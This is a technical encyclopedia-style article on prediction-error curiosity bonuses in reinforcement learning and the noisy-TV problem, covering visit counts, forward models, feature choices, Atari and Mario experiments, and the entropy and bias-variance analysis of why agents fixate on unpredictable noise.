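# Prediction-error curiosity and the noisy-TV problem

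## Exploration and rewards an agent gives itself

Prediction-error curiosity is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In many tasks rewards are rare, and a program that never receives one has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore add a second, small reward that the program gives itself whenever something happens that its own model of the world predicted badly. This reward draws the program towards unfamiliar places and fades as the model improves. The technique has a well-known weakness, the noisy-TV problem. Some things, such as static on an untuned television, stay unpredictable however long the program watches them, so a program rewarded for its own prediction errors can keep watching them indefinitely.

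### A maze with one reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation (such as a camera image or its position on a grid), takes an action, and gets back a reward, a single number that may be zero. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation, or state. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) cautions that the agent is only the component of an animal or robot that learns from reward, not the whole animal or robot. The mechanism that produces the reward can be inside the same body.

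Suppose the environment is a grid maze where the agent can step north, south, east or west. The agent gets a reward of 1 for stepping through the exit and 0 for every other step. The shortest way out takes 20 steps.

The agent's aim is to maximise its discounted return, which Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the next reward, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Only the next reward counts when γ = 0, while distant rewards count almost in full when γ is close to 1. The discount makes the agent prefer the short route out of the maze. With γ = 0.99, leaving in 20 steps gives a return of 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, while leaving in 200 steps gives about 0.14.

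A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. Under the best policy, the cell beside the exit has a value of 1, the cell before it 0.99, the one before that 0.98, and so on back to the start. The return at each step equals the next reward plus γ times the return one step later, so the agent can estimate each cell's value from its neighbour's. Once it has these estimates, it can reach the exit by repeatedly moving to the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

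But the agent can't improve its estimates until it has reached the exit once. Before then, every return it has seen is zero, so no policy looks better than any other and it moves at random. If each attempt ends after 20 steps and only one 20-step route leads out, the chance of success per attempt is 1 in 4²⁰, or roughly one in a trillion. Longer attempts improve the odds a great deal because the agent can undo a wrong turn, but dead ends use up much of the extra time, and a trap that sends the agent back to the start uses up more.

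The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is the standard real example. Its first level has 24 rooms, and its rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million. Even so, ordinary algorithms with no special exploration method reliably reach about 2,500 points, roughly half the average human score. Some other games are harder. In the paper's own runs, PPO, a standard algorithm, finished with an average score of 0 on both Venture and Pitfall! when given no help in exploring. Average human players score 1,188 on Venture and 6,464 on Pitfall!.

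### Exploration bonuses and visit counts

An exploration bonus replaces the task's reward with a sum:

rₜ = eₜ + βiₜ

The extrinsic reward eₜ comes from the task, such as the 1 at the exit. The agent computes the intrinsic reward iₜ, also called the bonus, to encourage its own exploration, and β sets the bonus's weight. At β = 0, the agent goes back to wandering. If β is very large, the bonus may outweigh the reward at the exit so much that the agent walks past it. Some researchers drop eₜ to see how much an agent can achieve with the bonus alone. Burda and colleagues write the sum without β and keep the bonus on a steady scale by dividing it by a running estimate of how much the intrinsic returns vary.

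The learning algorithm treats both parts of the sum in the same way, as Barto emphasizes, so nobody has to build a separate system for curiosity. The value function therefore includes future bonuses, and the agent will cross a long, familiar corridor to reach a place where the bonus is high. For the same reason, if the bonus never runs out somewhere in the environment, an agent with a good learning algorithm will tend to find that place and stay there.

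Barto doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between extrinsic and intrinsic reward in animals. Eating serves survival directly, while play serves it through more steps and with less certainty, and Barto sees a continuum between the two. The line is easier to draw for an artificial agent, because its designer knows which reward came from the task. The two rewards also differ over time. The reward for reaching the exit stays at 1, while a novelty bonus has to shrink as the agent gains experience.

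The simplest way to make the bonus shrink is to count visits. If n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the bonus can be 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s). Both formulas give 1 on the first visit. On the hundredth, 1/n(s) gives 0.01 and 1/√n(s) gives 0.1, so the square root leaves the agent more incentive to return. Over a hundred visits, the square-root bonuses total about 18.6, against 5.2 for 1/n(s). In the maze, the bonus soon falls close to zero in the cells near the start but is still 1 in each cell just beyond the explored region. The value function carries that difference back through the corridors, so the agent heads for the edge of the explored region, which eventually reaches the exit.

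A count-based bonus works when the states can be listed and the agent visits each one repeatedly. It fails with images because screens that differ by only a few pixels are counted as different states, and a game screen changes whenever an enemy moves or a timer ticks. As Burda and colleagues point out, the agent then visits most states at most once. Almost every count is 1, so the bonus is nearly the same everywhere and does little to guide exploration.

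A table of visit counts doesn't capture how similar two screens are. One remedy is the pseudo-count, which comes from a model that estimates how probable each image is given the images so far. The pseudo-count is calculated from how much that estimate changes after a new image, and it can be above zero even for a screen the agent has never encountered, if the screen resembles earlier ones. Burda and colleagues credit a 2016 system of this kind, by Marc Bellemare and colleagues, with exploring 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a record at the time.

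### Where prediction errors come from

Prediction error is another remedy. The agent trains a neural network to predict something about its experience and uses the network's error as the bonus. Networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error falls for similar screens as well as identical ones. This makes it a rough count that works with images. Even a network trained only to output zero for every input can supply a usable bonus, because its output gets closer to zero on inputs it has trained on. More commonly, the network is a forward model, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.

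The difficulty is that a large error can have several causes, and unfamiliarity is just one. Burda and colleagues list four:

1. The network has had too little data. The agent has entered this part of the maze once or never, and a few more visits would fix the error.
2. The thing to predict is random. If a door in the maze opens on the toss of a coin, no amount of watching will tell the agent whether it opens next time.
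3. The network is too limited for the problem, or it lacks information that the answer depends on. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, give the example of a robot that runs fast into a wall. Its bounce obeys classical mechanics, but to predict it the robot would need to know every physical property of its own body and of the wall.
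4. Training has failed. A network of this size could represent the right answer, and the optimisation process did not find it.

Prediction error is a reason to explore a place only when it comes from a lack of data, because going back then helps. If the error comes from anything else, going back is mostly wasted effort.

Two terms from statistics cover the first two causes. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and no amount of data removes it. The coin-operated door shows how they combine. Let p be the true probability that the door opens and q the network's prediction, and score an open door as 1 and a closed one as 0. The expected squared error is then

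(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is epistemic and shrinks towards zero as the agent sees more openings and q approaches p. The second term is aleatoric and is always 0.25 for a fair coin. When the agent measures its error at the door, it gets a single number that combines both terms, and it can't tell from that number how much of the error will go away.

The third and fourth causes fit this vocabulary less neatly. The robot's bounce is not random, so uncertainty about it is epistemic in principle, but more data will not help this robot much with the sensors it has. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, handle the problem by looking at the error that would remain once a particular model had learned all it could. This noise floor includes true randomness and whatever the model is too small or too badly trained to capture. It is probably more useful than true randomness alone for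 deciding where to explore, because the agent has to work with the model it has.

Confusing these causes can make an agent do worse than it would with no bonus. Bhaskara and Wang built a grid of 30 by 30 cells in which half the cells always show the same pattern and the other half show a new random pattern at every visit. They then measured how well each agent's model had learned the fixed half after 35,000 steps. An agent that walked at random ended with an average error of 2.35. With an exact visit count as its bonus the error was 5.59, and with raw prediction error it was 7.11. The test favors random walking because the grid has no inner walls, so a walker easily drifts into the learnable half, which would not happen in the 20-step maze. Still, the visit count did badly here because it rewards a rarely visited cell equally whether or not there is anything in it to learn, a problem unrelated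 to images.

### Where the idea came from

Jürgen Schmidhuber, working at the Technical University of Munich, published both the original scheme and the first objection to it. A 1990 technical report and then *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed the raw-error version, in which a controller receives reward whenever its world model's predictions are wrong. The "boredom" in the title arises because the reward in a situation disappears as the model gets better at predicting it, so the controller moves on to parts of the environment that it still cannot predict.

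In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, published the same year (1991), Schmidhuber objected that a controller rewarded for prediction error will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep collecting reward there, even though the model can't be expected to improve. He saw a related problem with things that are learnable but hard, since a sensible learner would start with the easy parts. He proposed rewarding improvement in the model's predictions instead of their error, and simply added this curiosity reward to the external reward. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), he wrote that the first version had optimistically assumed that a predictor with a high error would improve.

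The paper with "curiosity and boredom" in its title proposed rewarding raw error, and *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* proposed rewarding improvement. Later authors agree on this but label the papers inconsistently. In the reference list of Burda and colleagues, "1991a" is the improvement paper and "1991b" is the raw-error paper. Bhaskara and Wang reverse the letters. Schmidhuber's own 2005 list gives "1991c" to the raw-error paper and "1991a" to a technical report on improvement. Readers therefore need to check the reference list to know which paper a citation to "Schmidhuber 1991a" refers to.

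A second line of work began in developmental robotics, which tries to build robots that acquire skills in stages, as infants do. Oudeyer and colleagues drew on psychology. Robert White had argued that hunger and similar needs cannot explain why animals explore, and that exploration must be rewarding in itself. Daniel Berlyne had observed that the most rewarding situations are between the familiar and the completely new. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow similarly holds that people find tasks slightly beyond their present skill the most rewarding. If Berlyne and Csikszentmihalyi are right about people, a robot that always seeks the largest possible surprise does not explore much like a curious child.

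Oudeyer and colleagues sorted the existing systems into those that maximise error and those that maximise progress, and they placed an earlier system, which Kaplan and Oudeyer had published in 2004, in the second group. Schmidhuber, however, wrote in 2005 that Kaplan and Oudeyer had started with raw prediction errors and switched later. The title of the 2004 paper, *Maximizing learning progress*, supports Kaplan and Oudeyer's version. Oudeyer and colleagues acknowledged that error-seeking had proved efficient when the relationship to learn was learnable and deterministic and the noise was uniform. None of these conditions is guaranteed for a robot in an ordinary room.

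## Rewarding the errors of a forward model

Most researchers have the forward model predict a short list of numbers that describes the next observation, called its features, instead of the image itself. Write xₜ for the observation at time t, aₜ for the action and φ(x) for the features of x. The bonus is then

iₜ = −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ)

where p is the probability that the model gave in advance to the features that actually followed. The name for this quantity is surprisal. An outcome the model was certain of has a surprisal of 0. An outcome with a predicted probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a predicted probability of 1/100 has 4.6.

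Features usually vary continuously, so the model needs a probability density. The simplest choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the model's best guess f(xₜ, aₜ), with a variance σ² that never changes. Its negative logarithm is

‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖² / 2σ² + constant

The constant is the same for every transition and σ² only sets the scale, so the bonus is effectively the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's predicted and actual values. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) rewarded their agent with this sum times a scaling factor in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) also used the squared error in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*.

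With a fixed variance, the model can output a best guess but not a measure of its uncertainty. A more flexible density would not remove the main weakness. Burda and colleagues point out that even a perfect model has an average surprisal equal to the entropy of the transition, which measures how random the outcome is. At the coin-operated door, the surprisal is 0.69 on every try.

### One training cycle

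In the Atari experiments of Burda and colleagues, one cycle goes as follows.

1. Act. The policy chooses an action from the last four frames of the game, which the agent receives as grey images of 84 by 84 pixels.
2. Predict. The forward model takes the same frames and the action, and outputs a guess at the 512 features of what comes next.
3. Observe. The game produces the next frame, and a second network computes its actual features.
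4. Pay the error. The squared difference between guess and fact becomes the bonus for that step.
5. Update the model. Training moves the guess towards the actual features, so the same transition earns less next time.
6. Update the policy. The learning algorithm, PPO, makes actions more likely if they led to higher returns than expected.

Suppose there are only two features. The model predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the truth is (1.0, 0.3), so the agent earns a reward of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. If training halves each gap after every visit, the agent earns 0.25 for the same transition on the second visit and about 0.06 on the third.

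In practice the agent collects a large batch of transitions before learning from any of them. Burda and colleagues ran 128 copies of a game for 128 steps each, which gives 16,384 transitions, and then trained on that batch three times. The agent has to calculate the bonus for a transition before the forward model trains on it, because training reduces the prediction error. This matters more than the order of the two updates.

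The model is trained to reduce its prediction errors, while the policy is trained to find large ones. The reward for visiting a place therefore changes during training. A corridor that gave a large bonus an hour ago may now give almost none. Errors also differ in size from game to game. A value function fitted to large early bonuses would be far too high later, so Burda and colleagues divide the bonuses by a running estimate of their scale, as in their work on random network distillation. All the bonuses at a given moment are divided by the same number, so the most surprising places still give the largest ones. But the division can offset some of the general fall in error, so the bonus for a familiar place falls more relative to other bonuses than in absolute terms.

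*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (Stadie, Levine and Abbeel, 2015), an early version with deep networks, scaled the errors differently. It divided each error by the largest error so far and then by the time elapsed, so the bonus shrinks over time whether or not the model improves. This would eventually make the bonus for watching television static negligible, but it would shrink the bonus for an unexplored doorway at the same rate.

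### Why errors should lead to new places

The case for the bonus rests on three premises:

1. The model's error is large where it has had little data.
2. The error falls as the agent returns and the model trains.
3. The policy learns to go where the bonus is large.

If all three hold, the agent heads for places it has rarely visited, stays until the model has learned them, and moves on.

The premise that error falls with visits requires a predictable environment. Stadie and colleagues note in their conclusion that their method treats every wrong prediction as a fault in the model, which is correct in a deterministic environment but wrong in a random one. More than a decade later, *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) likewise concludes that surprisal excels in deterministic environments and fails in stochastic ones.

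Even in a predictable world, a prediction-error bonus works only if the model remembers what it has learned. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) describes agents exploring photorealistic indoor scenes in which nothing else moves. With the forward model of Pathak and colleagues, agents ended up spinning in place or stuck against furniture and walls. That model learns general regularities over its lifetime but keeps no record of the current flat, so it makes new errors in rooms the agent has already seen and rewards the agent for them again. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) reports a similar problem in MiniGrid, a simple grid world of connected rooms. The same bonus helped at three and four rooms, but it kept rewarding the agent for turning around, and by six rooms it had almost no advantage over plain PPO.

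The assumption that error is large where data are scarce can also fail. Stadie and colleagues found that their model at first predicted that the next frame would look like the current one. This guess is equally wrong nearly everywhere, so the bonus gave the agent little guidance until after about five rounds of training, or 250,000 steps. In the game Q\*bert, the background changes colour after the first level, and the model could not adapt quickly. Almost every state then earned nearly the same bonus, and the final score was about 3,300, compared with 4,649 without the bonus.

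Seeking surprise can also differ from seeking knowledge, as Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) show with a small example in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* A machine has an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display switched off. Play keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. The first observation has four equally likely outcomes in either mode, so it is equally surprising in both, but it depends on the alarm only in inspection mode. After that, only play mode produces further surprisal. Viteri and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises discounted surprisal skips the inspection, whatever the discount factor. A better model would not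 help, since the agent already has the correct probabilities.

### What the model should predict

The most direct approach is to predict each pixel of the next image, but this works badly. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. The position of each leaf makes no difference to the agent, but it is nearly impossible to predict, so the pixel error stays high for as long as the agent watches.

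Pixel errors also give each pixel the same weight, however little it matters. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the model puts a four-pixel ball in the wrong place, the squared error rises by at most 8, because four pixels are wrong where the model predicted the ball and four are wrong where the ball is. A flicker of 0.05 across all 7,056 pixels of an 84 by 84 image adds about 18. In the experiments of Stadie and colleagues, a model that predicted raw frames gave nearly equal bonuses at most time steps, and Burda and colleagues found that pixel-based curiosity did poorly in every environment where they tried it.

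Pixels are still usable with enough filtering. In *Remember to be Curious*, the forward model generates an image of the view it predicts, and the system blurs and shrinks both the predicted and the real image before comparing them. It then gives a fixed reward if the error exceeds a threshold, so a finely patterned carpet produces no more reward than a plain one once the blur has removed the pattern.

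The more common remedy is to predict features, which Burda and colleagues say should be compact, sufficient and stable. Compact features are few in number and leave out irrelevant detail, which makes them easier to predict. Sufficient features keep everything important, because the agent gets no bonus for discovering something the features omit. Stable features don't change during training. When features do change, the error in a familiar room can rise even though the room is the same. A network that outputs the same numbers for every image produces compact and stable features, but they are useless because the model soon predicts them without error and the agent then gets no bonus.

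Burda and colleagues compared four options:

| What the model predicts | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random features | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Autoencoder features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse-dynamics features | Yes | Maybe | No |

Random features come from a network that keeps its random starting weights. An autoencoder learns to compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. Burda and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which represents each code as a probability distribution. Its features keep most of the image, which can include the noise. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to infer which action the agent took between two observations, so they may leave out things the agent cannot immediately affect.

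No feature space meets all the requirements, so the choice has to be made by experiment. In tests by Burda and colleagues on eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros., the autoencoder did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and was somewhat unstable, and they dropped it from their larger comparison. Random features did surprisingly well given that they aren't learned. Burda and colleagues attribute this to the forward model having a fixed target and to Atari screens being simple enough for a random network to preserve what matters. If that is right, random features should do worse on richer images.

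Stadie and colleagues had used autoencoder features in 2015. They added their bonus to a deep Q-network, then the standard algorithm for Atari, and tested it on 14 games that were hard for earlier methods. On 7 of them, the agent with the bonus learned faster than agents using three other exploration strategies. In Bowling, the agent without a bonus kept repeating a throw that knocked down six pins. When the bonus was added, the forward model soon predicted that result well, so the bonus for it fell and the agent tried other release points. The score rose from 68 to about 130. In Montezuma's Revenge, every method scored 0. The runs were a tenth as long as those in the original deep Q-network work, so these results are better evidence about early learning than about final skill.

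### Playing games without seeing the score

Stadie and colleagues added a curiosity bonus to the game's own reward, while Burda and colleagues removed that reward and used the score only to evaluate the agent afterwards. Burda's group used 54 environments, made up of 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong, and two 3D mazes, one of which contained a television.

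They also hid the end of each episode from the agent. Reinforcement-learning software normally sends a signal when a game is over, and the learning algorithm then counts all later reward as zero. If the agent receives an average bonus of b per step and γ is 0.99, staying alive brings up to 100b in discounted future reward and dying brings none, so the agent learns to survive whether or not it finds anything new. In many games, survival alone brings a good score. Burda and colleagues note that an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive does well at Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. If the rewards were negative, the agent would learn to die as soon as possible. In both cases, the signal provides information about the task that a test of pure curiosity should exclude.

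Without the signal, death is a transition back to the start of the game. The agent has seen the start many times and predicts it well, so by dying it loses the larger bonuses it was about to collect. In practice, agents did learn to avoid death because of these curiosity bonuses.

Agents using inverse-dynamics features collected more game reward than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using random features did so in 70%. For most of training, the figures were about 71% and 67%. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55% of the games. With 48 games, the difference between 75% and 70% is two or three games, which is weak evidence that one set of features is better. A random agent is also easy to outscore, but these agents never saw the score, and in some games they did comparably to agents trained on it.

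In Breakout, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the ball removes them, so hitting bricks makes the screen less predictable as well as earning points. Losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. Curiosity does not always raise the score, however. In Pong, the agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, which indicates that it was keeping the ball in play rather than trying to win. When Burda and colleagues put curious agents on both sides, the rallies grew so long that the Atari emulator broke down and began cycling through background colours. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play.

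The results on Mario depended heavily on computing power. When Burda and colleagues raised the number of parallel games from 128 to 2,048, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. They plotted progress against the number of updates, and each update in the larger run used 16 times as many games. The experiment therefore shows that a larger batch improves curiosity-driven training, but not whether it uses experience more efficiently.

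"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" also tested whether an agent that had explored one Mario level would explore another faster than an untrained agent, again with curiosity as the only reward. Training on Level 1-1 helped on Level 1-2 with both random and inverse-dynamics features. On Level 1-3, which has a night-time colour scheme, only the agent with inverse-dynamics features benefited, probably because a random network is not trained to give similar outputs for the same pipe in two colours. This is the study's clearest evidence of an advantage for learned features, although it comes from a single pair of levels.

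Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents score points because game designers reward novelty. A good designer arranges a game so that players keep meeting new things as they improve, and awards points along the way. This explanation fits Breakout and Mario well, and it means the Atari results may not carry over to an office or a warehouse, which isn't designed to keep presenting new things. Design cannot be the whole explanation, though, because curious agents also learned skills in tasks without a sequence of levels. One learned to intercept and strike two balls in a simulated juggling task, and a four-legged robot developed something like a walk. Curiosity rewarded movement in these tasks because moving objects and limbs are harder to predict than still ones.

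Adding curiosity to the game's own score gave a less striking result. Burda and colleagues added a curiosity bonus with a weight of 0.01 in five Atari games with sparse rewards, and the average score improved in four. It rose from 1,783 to 2,505 in Montezuma's Revenge but fell from 5,020 to 3,037 in Private Eye. They ran each game three times without tuning the weight, and did not consider the difference large.

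### Uses since 2025

Researchers still use forward-model error as a bonus, increasingly to gather training data for other models. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards inside Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined experience. The agents first explored without a task. The researchers then trained a policy for a specific task inside the learned model and measured its performance. The simplest version of the bonus, the error in predicting the model's own internal features, gave an average gain of 17.7% across nine settings. Using inverse-dynamics features instead gave 12.8%.

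This somewhat changes what the 2018 results suggested about features. Dreamer's features come largely from reconstructing the observation, as an autoencoder's do, and Burda and colleagues had found such features unstable. Keller and colleagues conclude that a separate feature space adds little once an agent has a good world model. Plain forward-model error did especially well in Craftax, a game of gathering resources and making tools, when the agent had not practised the task itself. Overall, several more elaborate methods had higher average gains, up to 25.8%.

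In a similar use in robotics, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, used simulated robot arms to collect images for training a vision model. Their baseline rewarded the robot for images that the vision model reconstructed badly. Adding the forward model's error to the reward lowered the final reconstruction error on 3,000 separate test images by 6.8%, a modest gain given that results for their full method varied by about 4% between runs. The raw error also encouraged large, jerky movements, which change the picture more and are harder to predict. A corrected bonus, which compares each error with the error expected in that situation, lowered the reconstruction error by 14.5% and produced smoother motion.

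In *Remember to be Curious*, prediction error was the agent's only reward while it learned to explore buildings. The forward model was a 3D reconstruction that the system built as the agent moved, which solved the forgetting problem. After 512 steps in unfamiliar buildings, the agent had seen 66.7% of the reachable surfaces, compared with 64.9% for the best competing method, which relied on a depth sensor. By 1,024 steps, the two methods had almost the same coverage. The exploration training also helped the agent learn to find apples and to reach a place shown in a photograph. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sparse-Reward Search in Commutative Algebra* (2026) uses the bonus of Pathak and colleagues in a mathematical search where rewards are rare.

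In *What You Think is What You See*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) also gave this bonus to an agent built on a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. The agent wrote down what it expected to see after its next action. A small network translated the model's internal representation of that prediction into image features, and the agent earned a bonus for the mismatch with the real image. On five kinds of task with sparse rewards, the overall score rose from 0.76 to 0.80, and the success rate on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban rose from 0.61 to 0.74. The bonus tended to disappear too soon, because the small network quickly learned superficial matches and its error fell sharply while there was still plenty to explore. Li and colleagues therefore reset the network whenever its error stopped changing.

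In *ScreenExplorer*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to explore a real Linux desktop with mouse and keyboard. Forward-model error was one of several rewards, and without it the agent struggled even to produce valid commands. Their explanation is that the training algorithm learns by comparing the rewards of different actions in a batch, and the forward-model bonus made those rewards differ more. They also found that once the agents could use the desktop, the agents got stuck on things that were always new, such as the first item on a news page or a video site.

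## The noisy-TV problem: definition, variants and observed cases

The desktop agents that got stuck on a news page encountered a version of the noisy-TV problem. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares an agent caught this way to a gambler at a slot machine. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) call robust exploration near sources of noise an open problem. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on agents built on language models, lists the noisy-TV problem as a well-known difficulty for prediction-error rewards.

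### What a perfect model cannot predict

Let p be the true probability of each possible outcome and q the probability that the model gives it. The average surprisal is then

−Σ p log q = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy of the outcome. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p, and is zero when they match. Training can shrink the divergence but not the entropy, which is a property of the environment. With a perfect model, only the entropy remains, so the agent will seek out the most random transitions it can reach, as Burda and colleagues conclude in their large-scale study.

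A door that always opens has an entropy of 0 nats, a fair coin 0.69, a fair die 1.79, and a television that jumps to one of 30 equally likely channels 3.40. An agent that knew the exact probabilities for all four would still watch the television, because its entropy, and so its expected bonus, is the highest. Watching it forever would yield a total discounted bonus of 3.40/(1 − γ), or 340 when γ is 0.99.

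Noise causes this problem only when some places have more of it than others. If every observation contained the same amount of static, the static would add the same constant to the bonus everywhere and would not change which places the agent prefers.

For an agent rewarded for squared error, the variance of the outcome takes the place of its entropy, and the two measures can rank pixels differently. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1. A pixel that is black or white with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 nats and a variance of 0.25. A pixel that takes any of 256 grey levels with equal probability has a higher entropy, 5.55 nats, but a lower variance, 0.084. An agent rewarded for surprisal would therefore prefer the grey pixel, while one rewarded for squared error would prefer the black-and-white pixel.

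### Noise, bias and variance

Squared error has a standard split into three parts. Take a single number y that the model has to predict, such as the brightness of one pixel in the next frame, and hold the current state and action fixed. Let m be the true average of y. Let ŷ be the prediction of a model trained on one particular body of experience, and ȳ the average prediction over all the bodies of experience the agent might have collected. Then

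E[(y − ŷ)²] = E[(y − m)²] + (ȳ − m)² + E[(ŷ − ȳ)²]

The first term is the noise, which comes from the environment. The second is the squared bias, the error that models of this kind share regardless of their training data. The third is the variance, which arises because the model has learned from one limited sample. For a whole image, each term is a sum over pixels.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) uses this split to argue that curiosity should reward the agent for seeking high variance, because more experience reduces it. However, the agent observes only the total error. (In the paper's printed equation, the noise term mistakenly contains the current state instead of the next one, and the variance term subtracts the average observation instead of the average prediction.)

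Training can reduce some of a model's bias as well as its variance. A network that has had little training tends to make the same wrong guess whatever training data it has seen. For example, the model of Stadie and colleagues at first predicted that the next frame would look like the current one. This kind of error counts as bias, but further training removes it. The noise floor consists of the noise plus any bias and variance that the model can never remove.

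Suppose a pixel shows fair coin flips and a model predicts the average of the flips so far. After n flips, the model's expected squared error is the sum of 0.25 from noise, 0 from bias and 0.25/n from variance. This is 0.50 after one flip and 0.26 after 25. By then the agent has learned nearly everything about the coin, but the bonus has fallen by only about half.

### A coin-flip television and a corridor

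A minimal example has two places. One contains a television with a single pixel, which shows 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin. The agent's model has already learned the best prediction, 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25, whichever number appears. The other place is a corridor, entirely predictable but new to the agent. The error there starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth with every visit.

| Visits so far | Bonus in the corridor | Bonus at the television |
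|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.25 |
| 13 | 0.254 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 0.229 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.25 |

At first the bonus works as intended and the agent explores the corridor. After 14 visits to the corridor, the television's bonus is larger, and the agent prefers the television from then on. The corridor's bonuses would add up to 10 if the agent kept returning forever, while the television's bonuses pass that total after 40 visits and continue to grow.

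Suppose a second, unvisited corridor would give a bonus of 1 on the first visit. Whether the agent leaves the television for it depends on the distance. Assume each visit takes one step, γ is 0.99, and the agent earns nothing while walking. Staying at the television is worth 0.25/0.01 = 25. If the new corridor is 8 steps away, walking there, exploring it and coming back is worth about 25.3, so the agent goes. At 9 steps the trip is worth about 24.8, so the agent stays. The corridor's first bonus is four times the television's, but it would soon fade, and exploring the corridor would not make up for the bonus missed while walking.

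Bhaskara and Wang's grid world, where prediction error did worse than random walking, is a larger version of the same noisy TV. Each cell in its noisy half shows 200 independent coin-flip pixels. The lowest possible squared error is therefore 200 × 0.25 = 50, which they report as a distance of √50 ≈ 7.07.

### Seven hard cases

Static is only one form of the problem, and a bonus that copes with it may fail on another.

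| Case | Example | Truly random? | Does the agent set it off? | Do the images become familiar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen that is always on | A wall of static | Yes | No | No |
| Remote control | A button that changes the channel | Yes | Yes | Depends on the channels |
| A few pictures in random order | Three channels | Yes | Either | Yes |
| Endless new pictures | A new random image each time | Yes | Either | No |
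| Too hard to learn | A bunch of keys | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Hidden information | Another robot's goal | Not necessarily | No | Often |
| Random results of the agent's own movements | A wheel that slips | Yes | Yes | Often |

Hou and colleagues distinguish state noise, where the television is already on, from action-triggered noise, where the agent holds the remote. An always-on screen keeps changing no matter what the agent does, although the agent still chooses whether to look at it. Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* gives light shimmering off a waterfall as a natural example. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) write in *CIG* that an agent with a remote control has full control over when the picture changes and none over what appears. An agent that disregards everything outside its influence can ignore the waterfall, but that rule doesn't exclude the remote,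 because pressing the button changes the picture.

The number of pictures matters as much as who changes them. If a television switches at random among three channels, the agent soon becomes familiar with all three pictures, and a bonus for unfamiliar images fades. A forward model still cannot predict which channel comes next, so its surprisal stays at log 3, or 1.10 nats. If every picture is new, a bonus for unfamiliar images may not fade either.

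*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm shaking a bunch of keys. The keys follow ordinary mechanics, but where each one will end up is so hard to predict that the robot could keep playing with them and never try another object. The noise term is zero here, and the remaining error is mostly bias. Whether the keys trap the robot therefore depends on its model, and a large enough network with enough practice might learn to predict their movement.

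Behavior that depends on hidden information can look random. In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) imagine a curious warehouse robot that becomes distracted by another robot whose goal it does not understand. The second robot may be following a fixed plan. The curious robot should keep watching if it could eventually work out the plan, but is wasting its time if it has no way to do so. The two situations may look identical at the start.

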